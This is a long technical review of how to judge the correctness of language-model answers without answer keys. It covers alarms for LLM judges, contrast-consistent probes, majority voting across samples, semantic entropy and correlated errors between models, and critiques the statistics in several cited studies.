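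In *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges*, Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) reports that the alarm fires for any required accuracy above about 46%. Some of the true accuracies, broken down by label, were much lower. GPT-4 recognised only one of the seven ties (14%), and the benchmark's creators identified one of the four "a" items (25%). With a requirement of 40%, both graders would have failed, but the alarm would not have fired.

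The printed totals don't support the 46% threshold, however. Suppose the answer key had six "a" items, fifteen "b" items and four ties. The benchmark's creators could have been right on five "a" items, ten "b" items and all four ties, and GPT-4 on four, fifteen and three, so both would score at least two-thirds on every label. No key lets both score higher than two-thirds on every label. GPT-4's four "a" answers would allow at most five true "a" items, the creators' ten "b" answers at most fourteen true "b" items, and GPT-4's three "tie" answers at most four ties, which leaves two of the 25 items unaccounted for. The alarm should therefore fire, by its own rule, only once the required accuracy reaches about 67%, so it misses more than the paper reports.

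When the alarm does fire, it proves only that no answer key allows every judge to meet the requirement. It doesn't show which judge or label is at fault, and the problem may be the test itself, since a badly designed test may have no valid key.

The alarm can also miss disagreements because it compares only totals. Two judges who each answer "a" ten times and "tie" ten times have identical totals, even if they disagree on all twenty items. Comparing their answers item by item would reveal the disagreements, and Corrada-Emmanuel gives equations for doing so. Such comparisons still can't detect mistakes that both judges share, because their answers on those items match.

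### Errors that contradict nothing

A single model can make errors that are consistent with each other. Suppose a model converts miles to kilometres by multiplying by 1.5, when the right factor is about 1.61. It answers that 10 miles is 15 kilometres and 20 miles is 30 kilometres. For 30 miles it gives 45 kilometres, the sum of the other two, and it converts 15 kilometres back to 10 miles. The answers pass both the addition check and the reverse-conversion check, even though all of them are wrong.

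The model would pass these checks with any other conversion factor too. If $f(x) = cx$, then $f(x+y) = f(x) + f(y)$ for every value of $c$, and dividing by $c$ always reverses the conversion. The checks can show that the model uses the same factor throughout, but not that the factor is right.

A question that draws on separate knowledge might expose the error. If the model has also learned that a marathon is 26.2 miles, or 42.2 kilometres, its conversion rule gives 39.3 kilometres and contradicts that fact. Whether an error leads to a contradiction therefore depends on which questions are asked, and more varied questions have a better chance of exposing it. They still can't expose a mistake that all the relevant answers share.

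Consistent errors can outnumber correct answers. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) had four models grade mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting findings, and compared each grade with the one implied by the model's written reasoning. For MedGemma, the most accurate of the four by this measure, the two grades matched and were right in 34% of cases, and matched and were wrong in 56%, so matching grades were right only 38% of the time. For the other three models, the two grades matched and were wrong in 83% to 92% of cases.

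Looking inside the model doesn't remove the difficulty. Contrast-consistent search is a method that trains a small classifier, called a probe, on the numbers a model computes internally as it reads a statement. It uses no labels. For a yes-or-no question, let $p^+$ be the probe's probability when the text ends in "Yes" and $p^-$ its probability when the text ends in "No". Training minimises

$$\bigl[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\bigr]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

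The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second penalises a probe that puts both probabilities near 0.5. The hope was that few things besides the truth would satisfy both conditions.

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that any yes-or-no property of the questions satisfies them perfectly. Let $h$ be 1 if a question has the property and 0 if it doesn't, and set $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1 - h$. Both terms are then zero, whether $h$ stands for "the answer is yes" or "the question contains the letter k".

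The proof doesn't show that training would pick an irrelevant property, so the researchers tested this. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts containing film reviews and trained probes on the model Chinchilla. The probes' accuracy at telling positive from negative reviews fell to 50%, the level of chance, and in many training runs the probes sorted the prompts perfectly by the added word. In a less artificial version, the prompts included the opinion of a character called Alice, and the probes learned to predict her opinion instead of whether the review was positive.

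### Removing the contradiction but not the error

A contradiction doesn't show which answer is wrong, so removing it can mean changing a correct answer. In the conversion example, the model gives two wrong distances, 15 kilometres for 10 miles and 30 for 20, and one correct one, 42.2 kilometres for the marathon. The quickest way to make them consistent is to change the marathon to 39.3 kilometres. The model then passes the check with three wrong answers.

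The same thing can happen with probabilities. Suppose an event and its opposite each have a true probability of 0.5, and the model forecasts 0.9 for the event and 0.5 for its opposite. The forecasts add up to 1.4 instead of 1, so their combined error must be at least 0.4. Lowering the second forecast to 0.1 brings the total to 1 but doubles the combined error from 0.4 to 0.8.

Kato's certificates have the same limitation. Each is a minimum value for a predictor's calibration error, computed from its incoherent answers alone. Kato tested four predictors on two datasets and obtained seven positive certificates, from 0.029 to 0.194, so the predictor in each case was miscalibrated by at least that much. A predictor whose answers are always coherent gets a certificate of zero even if those answers are unrelated to the truth, so Kato reads a zero as "not refuted".

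Improving one kind of consistency doesn't necessarily improve the others. Fluri and colleagues prompted GPT-4 to work out the opposite of each forecasting question and answer both together. Strong violations between an event and its opposite fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but strong violations between paraphrases rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

Coherence may still favour the truth if true answers fit together better than false ones. Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, develop a version of this argument to explain why some methods that train models without labels have matched training on correct labels. They define coherence as the probability a model assigns to a whole set of answers, with each answer predicted from the ones before it. High coherence is a stronger requirement than consistency, because a set of false answers can be free of contradictions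 but very improbable.

They consider a broad class of methods that combine some labelled examples with a preference for compressible sets of answers. They prove that the best worst-case guarantee in this class comes from using the probability distribution closest to the one that generated the correct answers. They argue that the best approximation available in practice is a pretrained language model. The information about what is true therefore comes from the pretraining data and the labels, and coherence helps extend it to new questions. If the pretraining data mostly used 1.5 kilometres to the mile, the wrong set of distances could be more coherent than the right one.

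## Agreement across repeated samples compared with answer keys in mathematics and science

In 2022, Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency, a change to chain-of-thought prompting that samples many written solutions instead of one and returns the most common final answer. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, using 40 samples raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B from 56.5% to 74.4%, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Voting this way removed about two-fifths of the model's errors without further training.

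The same book says that taking more than about 40 samples adds little. In 2024, Bradley Brown and colleagues found that majority voting stops improving while the share of problems with at least one right sample keeps growing. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 2% of its samples and one particular wrong answer in 40%. In 200 samples, the right answer has a 98% chance of appearing at least once, but the vote will almost certainly go to the wrong one. Picking out the right sample would take an external checker.

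### Fifty samples per question on GPQA and AIME

Ding tested whether the agreement rate also works as a measure of confidence, using data from a course assignment. Fifty-three graduate students sampled OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models on GPQA Diamond and AIME, 50 times per question. Each student ran one of three comparisons: GPT-4.1 nano against the larger GPT-4.1 mini, mini with and without a chain-of-thought prompt, or mini against the full GPT-4.1. On average, 2.5 students sampled the same question under the same conditions. Together they produced 265,000 samples, in 5,300 sets of 50.

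The rank correlation between the agreement rate and the correctness of the majority answer was positive in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, but it was never strong. It ranged from 0.20 to 0.59. These are the results for four of the six conditions, with accuracy and agreement measured on GPQA:

| Model and prompt | Majority answer right | Agreement of 80% or more | Right among those | Rank correlation, GPQA | Rank correlation, AIME |
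|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano, plain | 40% | 50% | 50% | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, plain | 52% | 62% | 64% | 0.35 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, chain-of-thought | 58% | 59% | 72% | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4.1, plain | 48% | 77% | 52% | 0.20 | 0.31 |

GPT-4.1 reached at least 80% agreement on 77% of its GPQA entries. Accepting only those majority answers raised the share of right answers from 48% to 52%, which hardly justifies giving up nearly a quarter of the questions. For mini with chain-of-thought, the same threshold raised the share from 58% to 72%. GPT-4.1's agreement rate averaged 0.89, and most of its scores were so close to the top of the scale that they did little to separate right answers from wrong ones.

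Many of the errors recurred when different students asked the same question. On 28% of the GPQA questions, every student who sampled GPT-4.1 got a high-agreement error in which at most 30% of the samples were right, and on half of the questions, at least one student did. The students wrote their own prompts, so neither sampling noise nor the wording of a single prompt can explain errors this persistent.

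Chain-of-thought clearly raised mini's accuracy per sample, by about 7 percentage points on both benchmarks. The evidence that it also made the agreement rate a better signal of correctness was weaker. The rank correlation rose by 0.12 on GPQA, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.27, and barely changed on AIME.

### Ding's scores and the published ones

GPT-4.1's score of 48% is much lower than published results suggest it should be. OpenAI reports GPQA Diamond scores of 66.3% for GPT-4.1, 65.0% for GPT-4.1 mini and 50.3% for GPT-4.1 nano. *GPT-4.1 Is a Mini Upgrade* quotes an independent run in which they scored 67%, 66% and 49%. All three models scored at least 10 points lower with the students' plain prompts, and GPT-4.1's score dropped the most.

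The choice of questions can't explain this. The students who ran GPT-4.1 tested it on 182 of the 198 GPQA questions. If the model gets 66.3% of the full set right, its accuracy on those 182 would still be about 63% even if it could answer all 16 missing questions. An unusual version of the model is also an unlikely explanation. Ding later repeated the comparison on 48 questions with a recorded version of each model, and GPT-4.1 again scored 48%, with an average agreement rate of 0.89.

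A faulty answer key is harder to dismiss, because some of the questions look ambiguous or mislabelled. But OpenAI's score also depends on the benchmark's key, so the students' copy would have to contain many extra errors. About a third of its entries would have to be wrong to lower GPT-4.1's score from 66% to 48%. With such a key, a model that answers 65% of the questions correctly would score around 47%, but mini scored 58% with chain-of-thought.

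That leaves the prompts, which I take to be the main cause only in the sense that they fit the numbers best.

Most students asked for an answer without asking for reasoning. If GPT-4.1 replies with a single letter, each of the 50 samples is a draw of one token, with no chain of reasoning that could vary and lead to a different answer. The lack of reasoning would lower accuracy and raise agreement, which is the pattern in the table.

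The AIME results are consistent with this. OpenAI reports that GPT-4.1 scored 48.1% on the 2024 contest and GPT-4.1 mini scored 49.6%. On a much larger set of AIME questions, the students measured 17% for GPT-4.1 with plain prompts and 44% for mini with chain-of-thought. Mini with plain prompts scored 24% in one group's tests and 36% in another's, so wording or answer extraction evidently mattered a good deal. The students' code counted responses it could not read as wrong. Ding mentions that such responses were frequent among the high-agreement errors on AIME, so some of those errors may be formatting failures.

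The 48% error rate therefore comes from prompts under which GPT-4.1 performed well below its best. Had the model scored its published 66.3% with the same 77% of questions above the threshold, between 14% and 44% of the high-agreement answers would have been wrong, depending on how many of its errors fell above the threshold. With chain-of-thought, 28% of mini's high-agreement answers were wrong. That figure is in the middle of the range and is probably a better guide to a sensibly prompted model of that generation.

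Ding also sampled three of Anthropic's Claude models ten times on each of 48 GPQA questions. Claude Opus 4.7, the largest, had the highest average agreement rate (0.94) but got only 58% right, compared with 63% for the mid-sized Claude Sonnet 4.6, a difference of about two questions. Among answers with at least 80% agreement, 36% were wrong for Opus, 20% for Sonnet and 43% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

These figures are harder to trust than the GPT-4.1 ones. The website *AI Benchmark Model* lists a GPQA score of 88.5% for Opus 4.7 with reasoning off, which would mean about 23 wrong answers on GPQA Diamond's 198 questions. The model got 20 wrong on Ding's 48 alone. Plain prompts don't explain the gap well, because Ding notes that the Claude models reason internally even when asked for a direct answer. Until someone finds the cause, the Claude results are weak support for the claim that the most consistent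 models are the most overconfident.

When a Claude model and GPT-4.1 were both marked wrong on a question, they had often chosen the same option. This happened in 10 of 15 cases for Haiku, 10 of 14 for Sonnet and 6 of 12 for Opus. Shared misconceptions would produce such matches, and so would errors in the answer key.

### Option order and other signals of confidence

Ding tested whether a preference for certain letters inflates agreement by sampling GPT-4.1 and mini on 48 GPQA questions, twelve for each correct letter, with the options in their original order and in two random orders. Mini's majority answer was the same option, regardless of its letter, in all three orders on only 35% of the questions, and GPT-4.1's was on 56%. Both models chose D about 15% of the time, regardless of which option was there, compared with the 25% expected from an even spread.

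Mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29% after shuffling, and GPT-4.1's from 46% to 39%. The size of mini's drop is puzzling because the correct letters were already evenly balanced, so a tendency to avoid D shouldn't lower accuracy more after a random shuffle than before it. Its 29% is also close to guessing, though it scores about 65% in other people's tests. With 48 questions, the confidence intervals overlap, so the drop may be partly due to chance. The change in the content of the chosen answers is better evidence of a position effect than the drop in accuracy.

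Other internal signals did no better than agreement. On 50 GPQA questions, mini's agreement rate had a rank correlation of 0.31 with correctness, compared with 0.21 for the model's stated confidence and 0.19 for P(True). Averaging the ranks of all three gave a correlation of 0.30 and reduced calibration error to 0.13, from 0.30 for agreement alone. The intervals are too wide to show which signal is best. On AIME, mini stated its confidence in a readable form on only 3 of 50 questions.

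Agreement was more useful for deciding when to stop sampling. In a simulation on the students' data, a rule that stopped once the samples agreed used an average of 19.8 samples per question instead of 50, or 60% fewer, with the same error rate. For mini with chain-of-thought, it used 82% fewer. However, the unchanged error rate was 60%.

Sending low-agreement questions to a larger model worked less well. Ding simulated a system that passed such questions from cheaper models to GPT-4.1, with accuracy peaking at 36%, compared with 40% when mini answered every question. The system did worse because GPT-4.1, as the students had prompted it, was no better than mini on the questions it received.

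### Questions on which voting does harm

In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) drew 64 samples from two small models for each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions. Voting raised the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B from 34.2% to 36.9% and that of Llama-3-8B from 27.3% to 31.3%. But on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama, the vote was less likely to be right than a single sample.

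Both results can hold because the gains were larger than the losses. Voting raised accuracy by as much as 66 or 70 percentage points on a few questions and lowered it slightly on many others. Bahuguna counts any decline as harm. If one sample in 64 is right, a single sample has a 1.6% chance of success and the full vote has none, so the question counts as harmed even though the model could hardly answer it. The percentages therefore show how often the most common answer was wrong on questions that the model sometimes got right, and they overstate the practical damage.

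High agreement was a poor sign of correctness for these models too. In the group of questions with the highest agreement, Qwen's majority answer was right 52.5% of the time. Llama's was right 28.6% of the time, lower than in its low-agreement group. Llama's overall accuracy was close to chance, and its high-agreement group contained only 21 of the 151 questions that Bahuguna had reserved for confirming the results.

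Bahuguna then tried using agreement to decide which questions were worth a full vote. The rule drew eight samples, accepted their majority answer if at least 75% agreed, and otherwise took the full vote of 64. As in Ding's simulation, this saved computation with little change in accuracy. The rule used 63% of the samples that full voting would need for Qwen and 71% for Llama, and its accuracy was within 0.2 percentage points of taking the full vote on every question. Using the answer key to pick the best number of votes for each question would have given 48.6% accuracy for Qwen and 44.0% for Llama, though part of that advantage comes from choosing the number of votes and scoring the answers on the same samples.

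The probabilities of the answer tokens did not help to choose between samples either. When a Qwen sample disagreed with the majority, the letter it gave was typically more than 700 million times as probable as the next option. Once the model had written out its reasoning, it gave almost all the probability to whichever letter that reasoning led to. The uncertainty was in which line of reasoning the model took, and only repeated sampling can reveal that.

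### Models trained to reason

Ding's main study left out reasoning models, which produce a long chain of reasoning before they answer. They are hard to compare with ordinary models because the two usually differ in size and training as well. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) avoided this problem by using Qwen3 models, whose reasoning can be switched on and off without changing the weights. The experiment used the 8-billion- and 32-billion-parameter versions, along with four other models, and drew eight samples per question on five benchmarks.

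The measure of interest is the probability that two wrong samples give the same wrong answer. If $n$ samples on a question are wrong and $n_a$ of them give answer $a$, it is

$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}.$$

With five wrong samples, four giving 12 and one giving 15, $C$ is (4 × 3)/(5 × 4) = 0.6. Voting works best when $C$ is low and the wrong answers are scattered. For the 8-billion-parameter model, Althoubi obtained these averages. The last column gives the value for wrong answers chosen at random:

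| Benchmark | Answer format | Reasoning off | Reasoning on | Random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | open | 0.38 | 0.51 | near 0 |
| AIME | open | 0.14 | 0.26 | near 0 |
| AMC (another mathematics contest) | open | 0.22 | 0.25 | near 0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 options | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.33 |
| MMLU-Pro (questions from many subjects) | 10 options | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.11 |

Reasoning raised the figure on every benchmark, and did so for the larger model as well. When two samples on a GPQA question are both wrong, they differ 35% of the time with reasoning off and 23% with it on. Disagreement therefore exposes a smaller share of the errors a model makes when reasoning is on.

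The two modes fail on different questions, which could skew the comparison. On MATH-500, the smaller model gave at least two wrong samples on 117 problems with reasoning off but on only 25 with it on, and those 25 might be unusually prone to shared mistakes. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only questions that both modes got wrong at least twice. The larger model had too few such questions on one benchmark. Reasoning raised the figure in all nine remaining comparisons, by a median of 0.12.

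Reasoning models are also wrong less often, which helps majority voting. On average, fewer than half of the samples were right on 36.9% of questions with reasoning off and 13.6% with it on. On MATH-500, going from one sample to eight removed about a quarter of the errors for both reasoning and non-reasoning models. A high-agreement answer from a reasoning model may well be more trustworthy than one from an ordinary model, because the reasoning model is right more often. But when a reasoning model is wrong, its samples are less likely to reveal the error by disagreeing.

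Althoubi tried seven ways of weighting votes by confidence on eight models and five benchmarks, and none of the 280 combinations beat plain majority voting after a correction for the number of tests. The weighted vote chose the same answer as the plain vote 98.5% of the time. In the 8-billion-parameter model, one of the confidence signals, a high probability for the answer's tokens, was associated with right answers when reasoning was off but with wrong answers when it was on.

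### Why agreement means more in mathematics

For every model and prompt that Ding tested, agreement was more closely related to correctness on AIME than on GPQA. This is partly because AIME's answer format allows wrong answers to vary much more than GPQA's does. Average agreement rates were between 0.39 and 0.61 on AIME and between 0.76 and 0.89 on GPQA, which left more room on AIME for agreement to separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

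The number of options only partly explains how often wrong answers coincide. In Althoubi's figures, they coincide almost as often on MMLU-Pro, which has ten options, as on GPQA, which has four. If the model were guessing, they would coincide a third as often on MMLU-Pro. Exam writers choose wrong options to tempt people who half understand the material, and a model with the same half-understanding may pick the same one every time. A mistaken belief about a chemical reaction, for example, leads to the same wrong product in each sample. An AIME solution has more places to go wrong, and errors at different steps usually lead to different integers.

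If this is right, the useful distinction is between errors of execution, which vary across samples, and errors of belief, which repeat. The subject is only a rough guide to which kind of error a model has made. The results within mathematics only partly fit this explanation. With reasoning on, half of the pairs of wrong answers on MATH-500 matched, twice the share on AIME, although both benchmarks have open answers. The MATH-500 figure for the smaller model came from only 25 problems, so a few faulty answer keys or badly worded problems would be enough to raise it.

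Within science, voting with Qwen2.5-7B did harm on 67% of chemistry questions, 50% of physics questions and 37% of biology questions in Bahuguna's study. This ordering may not hold for other models, because Llama-3-8B's rates in chemistry and physics were almost the same and GPQA Diamond contains only 19 biology questions.

### Answers in free text

Counting votes on free-text answers requires a way to compare their meanings. In 2024, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues published a method in *Nature* that measures *semantic entropy*. It sorts the samples into groups with the same meaning, treating two answers as equivalent if each implies the other, and calculates

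$$H = -\sum_c p(c)\log p(c),$$

where $p(c)$ is the share of probability in group $c$. If every sample means the same thing, there is one group and the entropy is zero. If the samples spread over many meanings, the entropy is high, which suggests that the model is making the answer up.

Like the agreement rate, semantic entropy does not detect errors that a model repeats in every sample. Althoubi cites an experiment by Tan and colleagues (2025), who drew 15 samples per question and separated out cases in which all the samples were wrong and had the same meaning. Semantic entropy distinguished wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.88 when the errors varied between samples, but 0.46, slightly worse than chance, when they did not.

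That second figure follows almost from the definition. When all the samples have the same meaning, their entropy is zero, the lowest possible value. An unvarying error can therefore at best tie with a right answer, so the AUROC can't exceed 0.5. It would be 0.46 if about 92% of the right answers also had zero entropy. The experiment does provide evidence that such errors occur and that larger models don't make fewer of them.

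Oh and Lee (2026), in *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*, train special summary tokens whose internal representations capture the meaning of a response. Their method uses these representations to select the response most consistent with the others and give it a confidence score, so voting is possible even when answers are paragraphs. Processing the tokens adds at most 0.9% to the running time. Across six short-answer and five long-answer benchmarks, the method had higher average accuracy than exact-match voting and two earlier methods for longer text, and its confidence scores had low calibration error.

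### Whether voting selects better reasoning

A majority answer may be right even if the solutions behind it are poor. In *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?*, Mehta (2026) tested whether voting also improves the reasoning. Mehta gave 100 GSM8K problems to GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, with one, five and 20 samples per problem. For each sample, Mehta also asked the model for an answer without any reasoning. If the two answers differed, the reasoning counted as faithful, meaning it had affected the result.

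GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 78% with one sample to 90% with five, then fell to 86% with 20, while the share of faithful samples stayed near half. Claude's accuracy fell from 78% to 74.3%, while its faithful share rose from 27% to 89% with five samples, then fell to 66% with 20. Mehta suggests that Claude overthinks when it must produce several solutions.

The design cannot support that explanation, because each sample is a separate request and the model gets no information about how many are drawn. Faithfulness is an average over samples, so drawing more of them should make the average more precise without moving it up or down. A jump from 27% to 89% therefore suggests a fault in the measurement. Missing data may be involved, since 74.3% is not a possible score on 100 problems. The only statistically significant change in accuracy was GPT-5.2's gain with five samples.

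The measure also has little to do with the quality of the reasoning. If a model can solve an easy problem without writing out its reasoning, a flawless written solution scores zero because the answer didn't change. A model that starts with the right answer and reasons its way to a wrong one gets the highest score. Voting doesn't change the individual solutions, so a better test would have an expert check them for errors and compare those that led to the majority answer with the rest.

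In one of Mehta's examples, a majority vote gets a simple problem wrong. Someone who earns $12 an hour babysits for 50 minutes, which comes to $10. A single sample gave the right answer, but of five samples, two gave $10 and three gave $12, the pay for a full hour.

### Repeating easy questions

Even the strongest models of late 2026 don't always repeat a right answer to an easy question. For *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a team at Google wrote 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The team tested 18 models and compared how often each model was right at least once in a family with how often it was right consistently across repeated attempts and variants.

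The five best models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, and each succeeded at least once in every family, but they were consistently right on an average of only 85.8% of the families. *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent* (Rojas, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led with 92.4%. For the weakest of the 18 models, the gap between occasional and consistent success was 80 percentage points.

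Repeated sampling can expose intermittent errors like these. A model that miscounts the mugs once in four attempts has an agreement rate of 75%, and its majority answer is right. The exam doesn't measure how often models make high-agreement errors, in which they repeat the same wrong answer. Its scores also don't apply to easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only seed questions that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong in four attempts. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and additional reasoning helped much less there than on text and symbolic tasks.

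## Agreement between different models and the errors they share

If a model has learned something false, it can repeat the mistake in every sample, so sampling it again won't expose the error. A model from another company might not have learned the same falsehood. How strongly its agreement supports the answer depends on how often it would accept that answer if it were false.

Suppose two models judge a set of false claims. The first accepts 10% of them and the second accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both models accept 0.5% of the claims. If the first model accepts every false claim that the second accepts, both accept 5%, ten times as many, even though each model is as accurate as before. The first model therefore rejects 90% of the false claims that the second accepts when their errors are independent, but none of them when the errors overlap this way.

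Gorbett, Shaham and Jana give the general formula in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*. Let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and $\rho$ the correlation between their errors. The covariance of the errors is the rate at which both models err minus $p_1p_2$. It also equals $\rho$ times the two standard deviations, each of which is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. The rate of false agreement is therefore

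$$\mathrm{FA} = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

In the example, both models are wrong on 0.5% of questions if the correlation between their errors is 0, and on 5% if it is 0.69. The overlap can't exceed 5%, because the better model gets only 5% of questions wrong.

These figures are shares of the false claims, not of the claims that both models accept. Suppose 900 of 1,000 claims are false and both models accept all 100 true ones. About 4% of the claims that both accept are false if the models' errors are independent, and 31% are false if the errors fully overlap. The overlap therefore matters a great deal on open problems, where most attempts fail.

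### How often two models choose the same wrong answer

On yes-or-no claims, two wrong answers always match. With more options, two models can both be wrong and still disagree. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often wrong answers match, using two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer when both err | If they chose at random |
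|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42.3% | 12.7% |
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33.3% |

Every pair of models on the Hugging Face leaderboard, and 97.5% of the pairs on HELM, gave the same wrong answers more often than chance would produce. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the HELM questions that both got wrong, although neither company has announced any connection between them. Ding also found that GPT-4.1 had more matching errors with the two smaller Claude models on GPQA than chance would produce.

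For a third dataset, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, in 1,800 pairings. Ratings have no single wrong option for two models to share, so Kim and colleagues calculated how far each model's ratings differed from a human's on the 450 pairings that people had rated, then correlated these differences between models. The correlation was about 0.65 for two models of average accuracy from different companies. This is weaker evidence of shared error, because if a person rates a good résumé too low, both models will appear to have rated it too high.

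More accurate models were more likely to share the same wrong answers. In the paper's regression for HELM, two models of average accuracy from different companies give the same wrong answer on about 60% of the questions they both get wrong. For two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate, the figure is about 74%. Coming from the same company adds only 2 percentage points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the same rise in accuracy adds 5 points, a shared company adds 7 and a shared architecture adds 8. Errors in the answer key may explain part of the accuracy effect, because when the key is wrong, two good models will both choose the correct option and be marked wrong.

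These overlaps distort evaluations that use one model's answers as the key for grading another's. The judge model marks every mistake it shares as correct, so it overrates weaker models, especially those from the same company. It also underrates stronger models, because it marks their correct answers wrong when its own are mistaken.

### The consistency floor

The formula for false agreement requires knowing which claims are false. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana find a minimum for false agreement without that knowledge by checking whether two models contradict themselves on the same claims. They pair each claim with a complement, such as "61 is less than 72" with "61 is greater than 72", so that exactly one of the two is true. If both models accept both claims, they have accepted the same false claim. The share of pairs on which this happens is the consistency floor.

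In the paper's example, two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. In six of the ten, both models also accept the true claim, so the contradiction reveals the error. In the other four, both reject the true claim, which looks the same as agreeing on the truth. The rate of false agreement is therefore 10%, but the floor calculated from the contradictions is only 6%.

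Unlabelled answers can't establish a higher minimum for the rate of false agreement, because swapping the labels "true" and "false" within a pair turns a correct agreement into a shared error without changing the models' answers. The best upper limit is the share of pairs on which both models accept the same claim. This limit is valid but nearly useless. For the models' text outputs, its median was between 71% and 94%, depending on the dataset, while the median rate of false agreement was between 2% and 33%.

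The experiment used 15 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters. The five datasets covered simple facts, popular misconceptions, two kinds of reading comprehension and film reviews. The researchers recorded each model's verdict both as the probability of "Yes" as its next token and as the output of a probe they had trained on labelled examples.

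| How the verdict was read | False claims that both models accept |
|---|---|
| Text output, accepting a claim if "Yes" is more likely than not | 30.2% |
| Text output, accepting as many claims as the probe does | 13.3% |
| Probe | 9.1% |

The first figure is so high mainly because the models answer "Yes" too often. The second corrects for that bias, so it is the fairer comparison with the probe. Two probes share fewer mistakes because each makes fewer. The part of false agreement that independent errors would produce ($p_1p_2$) fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the part due to correlation barely changed, from 4.0% to 3.7%. The probes' mistakes are therefore no more independent than those in the text answers.

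The floor certified between 71% and 98% of the false agreement in the raw text outputs, depending on the dataset. A model that says yes to almost everything contradicts itself constantly, so this result is weak evidence that the floor can detect subtler errors. With the bias toward yes removed, the floor certified 30% to 78% of the false agreement. For probes, it certified 5% to 77%. The lowest figure came from probes on BoolQ, a set of reading-comprehension questions. In 73% of the false agreements on BoolQ, both probes accepted the false claim and rejected the true one.

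On the reading and film-review datasets for which the researchers could build complements, 8% to 37% of the claims that both models accepted after bias correction were false, but the floor certified only 2% to 11% as false. On simple facts, fewer than 3% of the jointly accepted claims were false. A model that never contradicts itself has a floor of zero however often it is wrong, so the floor is least informative about the most consistent models.

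### Choosing a different family

A common recommendation is to choose the second model from a different family, meaning another developer's line of models. In the probe results, this reduced the average correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but false agreement fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of probe, false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Rates for individual pairs of models ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so knowing the models' families reveals little about how often a particular pair will falsely agree.

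The formula shows why the benefit is so small. If two models have error rates of 10% and 5%, reducing the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 lowers the rate of false agreement from 2.85% to 2.20%. Halving both error rates while keeping the correlation at 0.36 lowers it to 1.35%.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana also trained a detector to find the false claims among those that both probes accepted. It reached an AUROC of 0.82 on data like its training data but about 0.65 on unfamiliar datasets. A detector that used only the better model did slightly better than one that used both. An ordinary probe trained to recognise true statements reached 0.90, which suggests that the best way to find shared errors is a more accurate checker.

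All of these figures describe verdicts on short, fixed claims with reasoning switched off. Errors in long mathematical solutions may overlap more or less than these do. The formula and the floor still apply to such solutions, but the floor requires valid complements. If both claims in a pair were true, the pair would be counted as a shared error even though there was none.

### Votes of many models

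When many models answer a question, at least one is usually right, but a majority vote may still pick a wrong answer. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority vote scored 84.3%, below the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 90.5%. When models were wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

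The researchers conclude that the models collectively know the answers and that correlated errors prevent a vote from recovering them. But the 98.4% is poor evidence that the models know the answers, because each question has four options, and at least one of 15 people guessing at random would be right on 98.7% of the questions. The vote also lost because the weakest models, which scored below 60%, had as many votes as the strongest. The vote still beat 11 of the 15 models, which is useful to someone who doesn't know which model is best.

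Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, studied how often every model fails at once. A vote can't choose a right answer that nobody gave, so this rate limits the accuracy of any vote. The correlations between pairs of models don't determine it, as a small example with three models and four yes-or-no questions shows:

| Question | Models that are wrong, case 1 | Models that are wrong, case 2 |
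|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and B | C |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | B and C | A |

In both cases, each model is wrong on two of the four questions, and each pair of models is wrong together on exactly one, so all the pairwise correlations are zero. The models never all fail together in case 1, but they do on one question in case 2. The vote is nevertheless right on only one question in case 1 and on three in case 2, so a low rate of joint failure doesn't guarantee an accurate vote.

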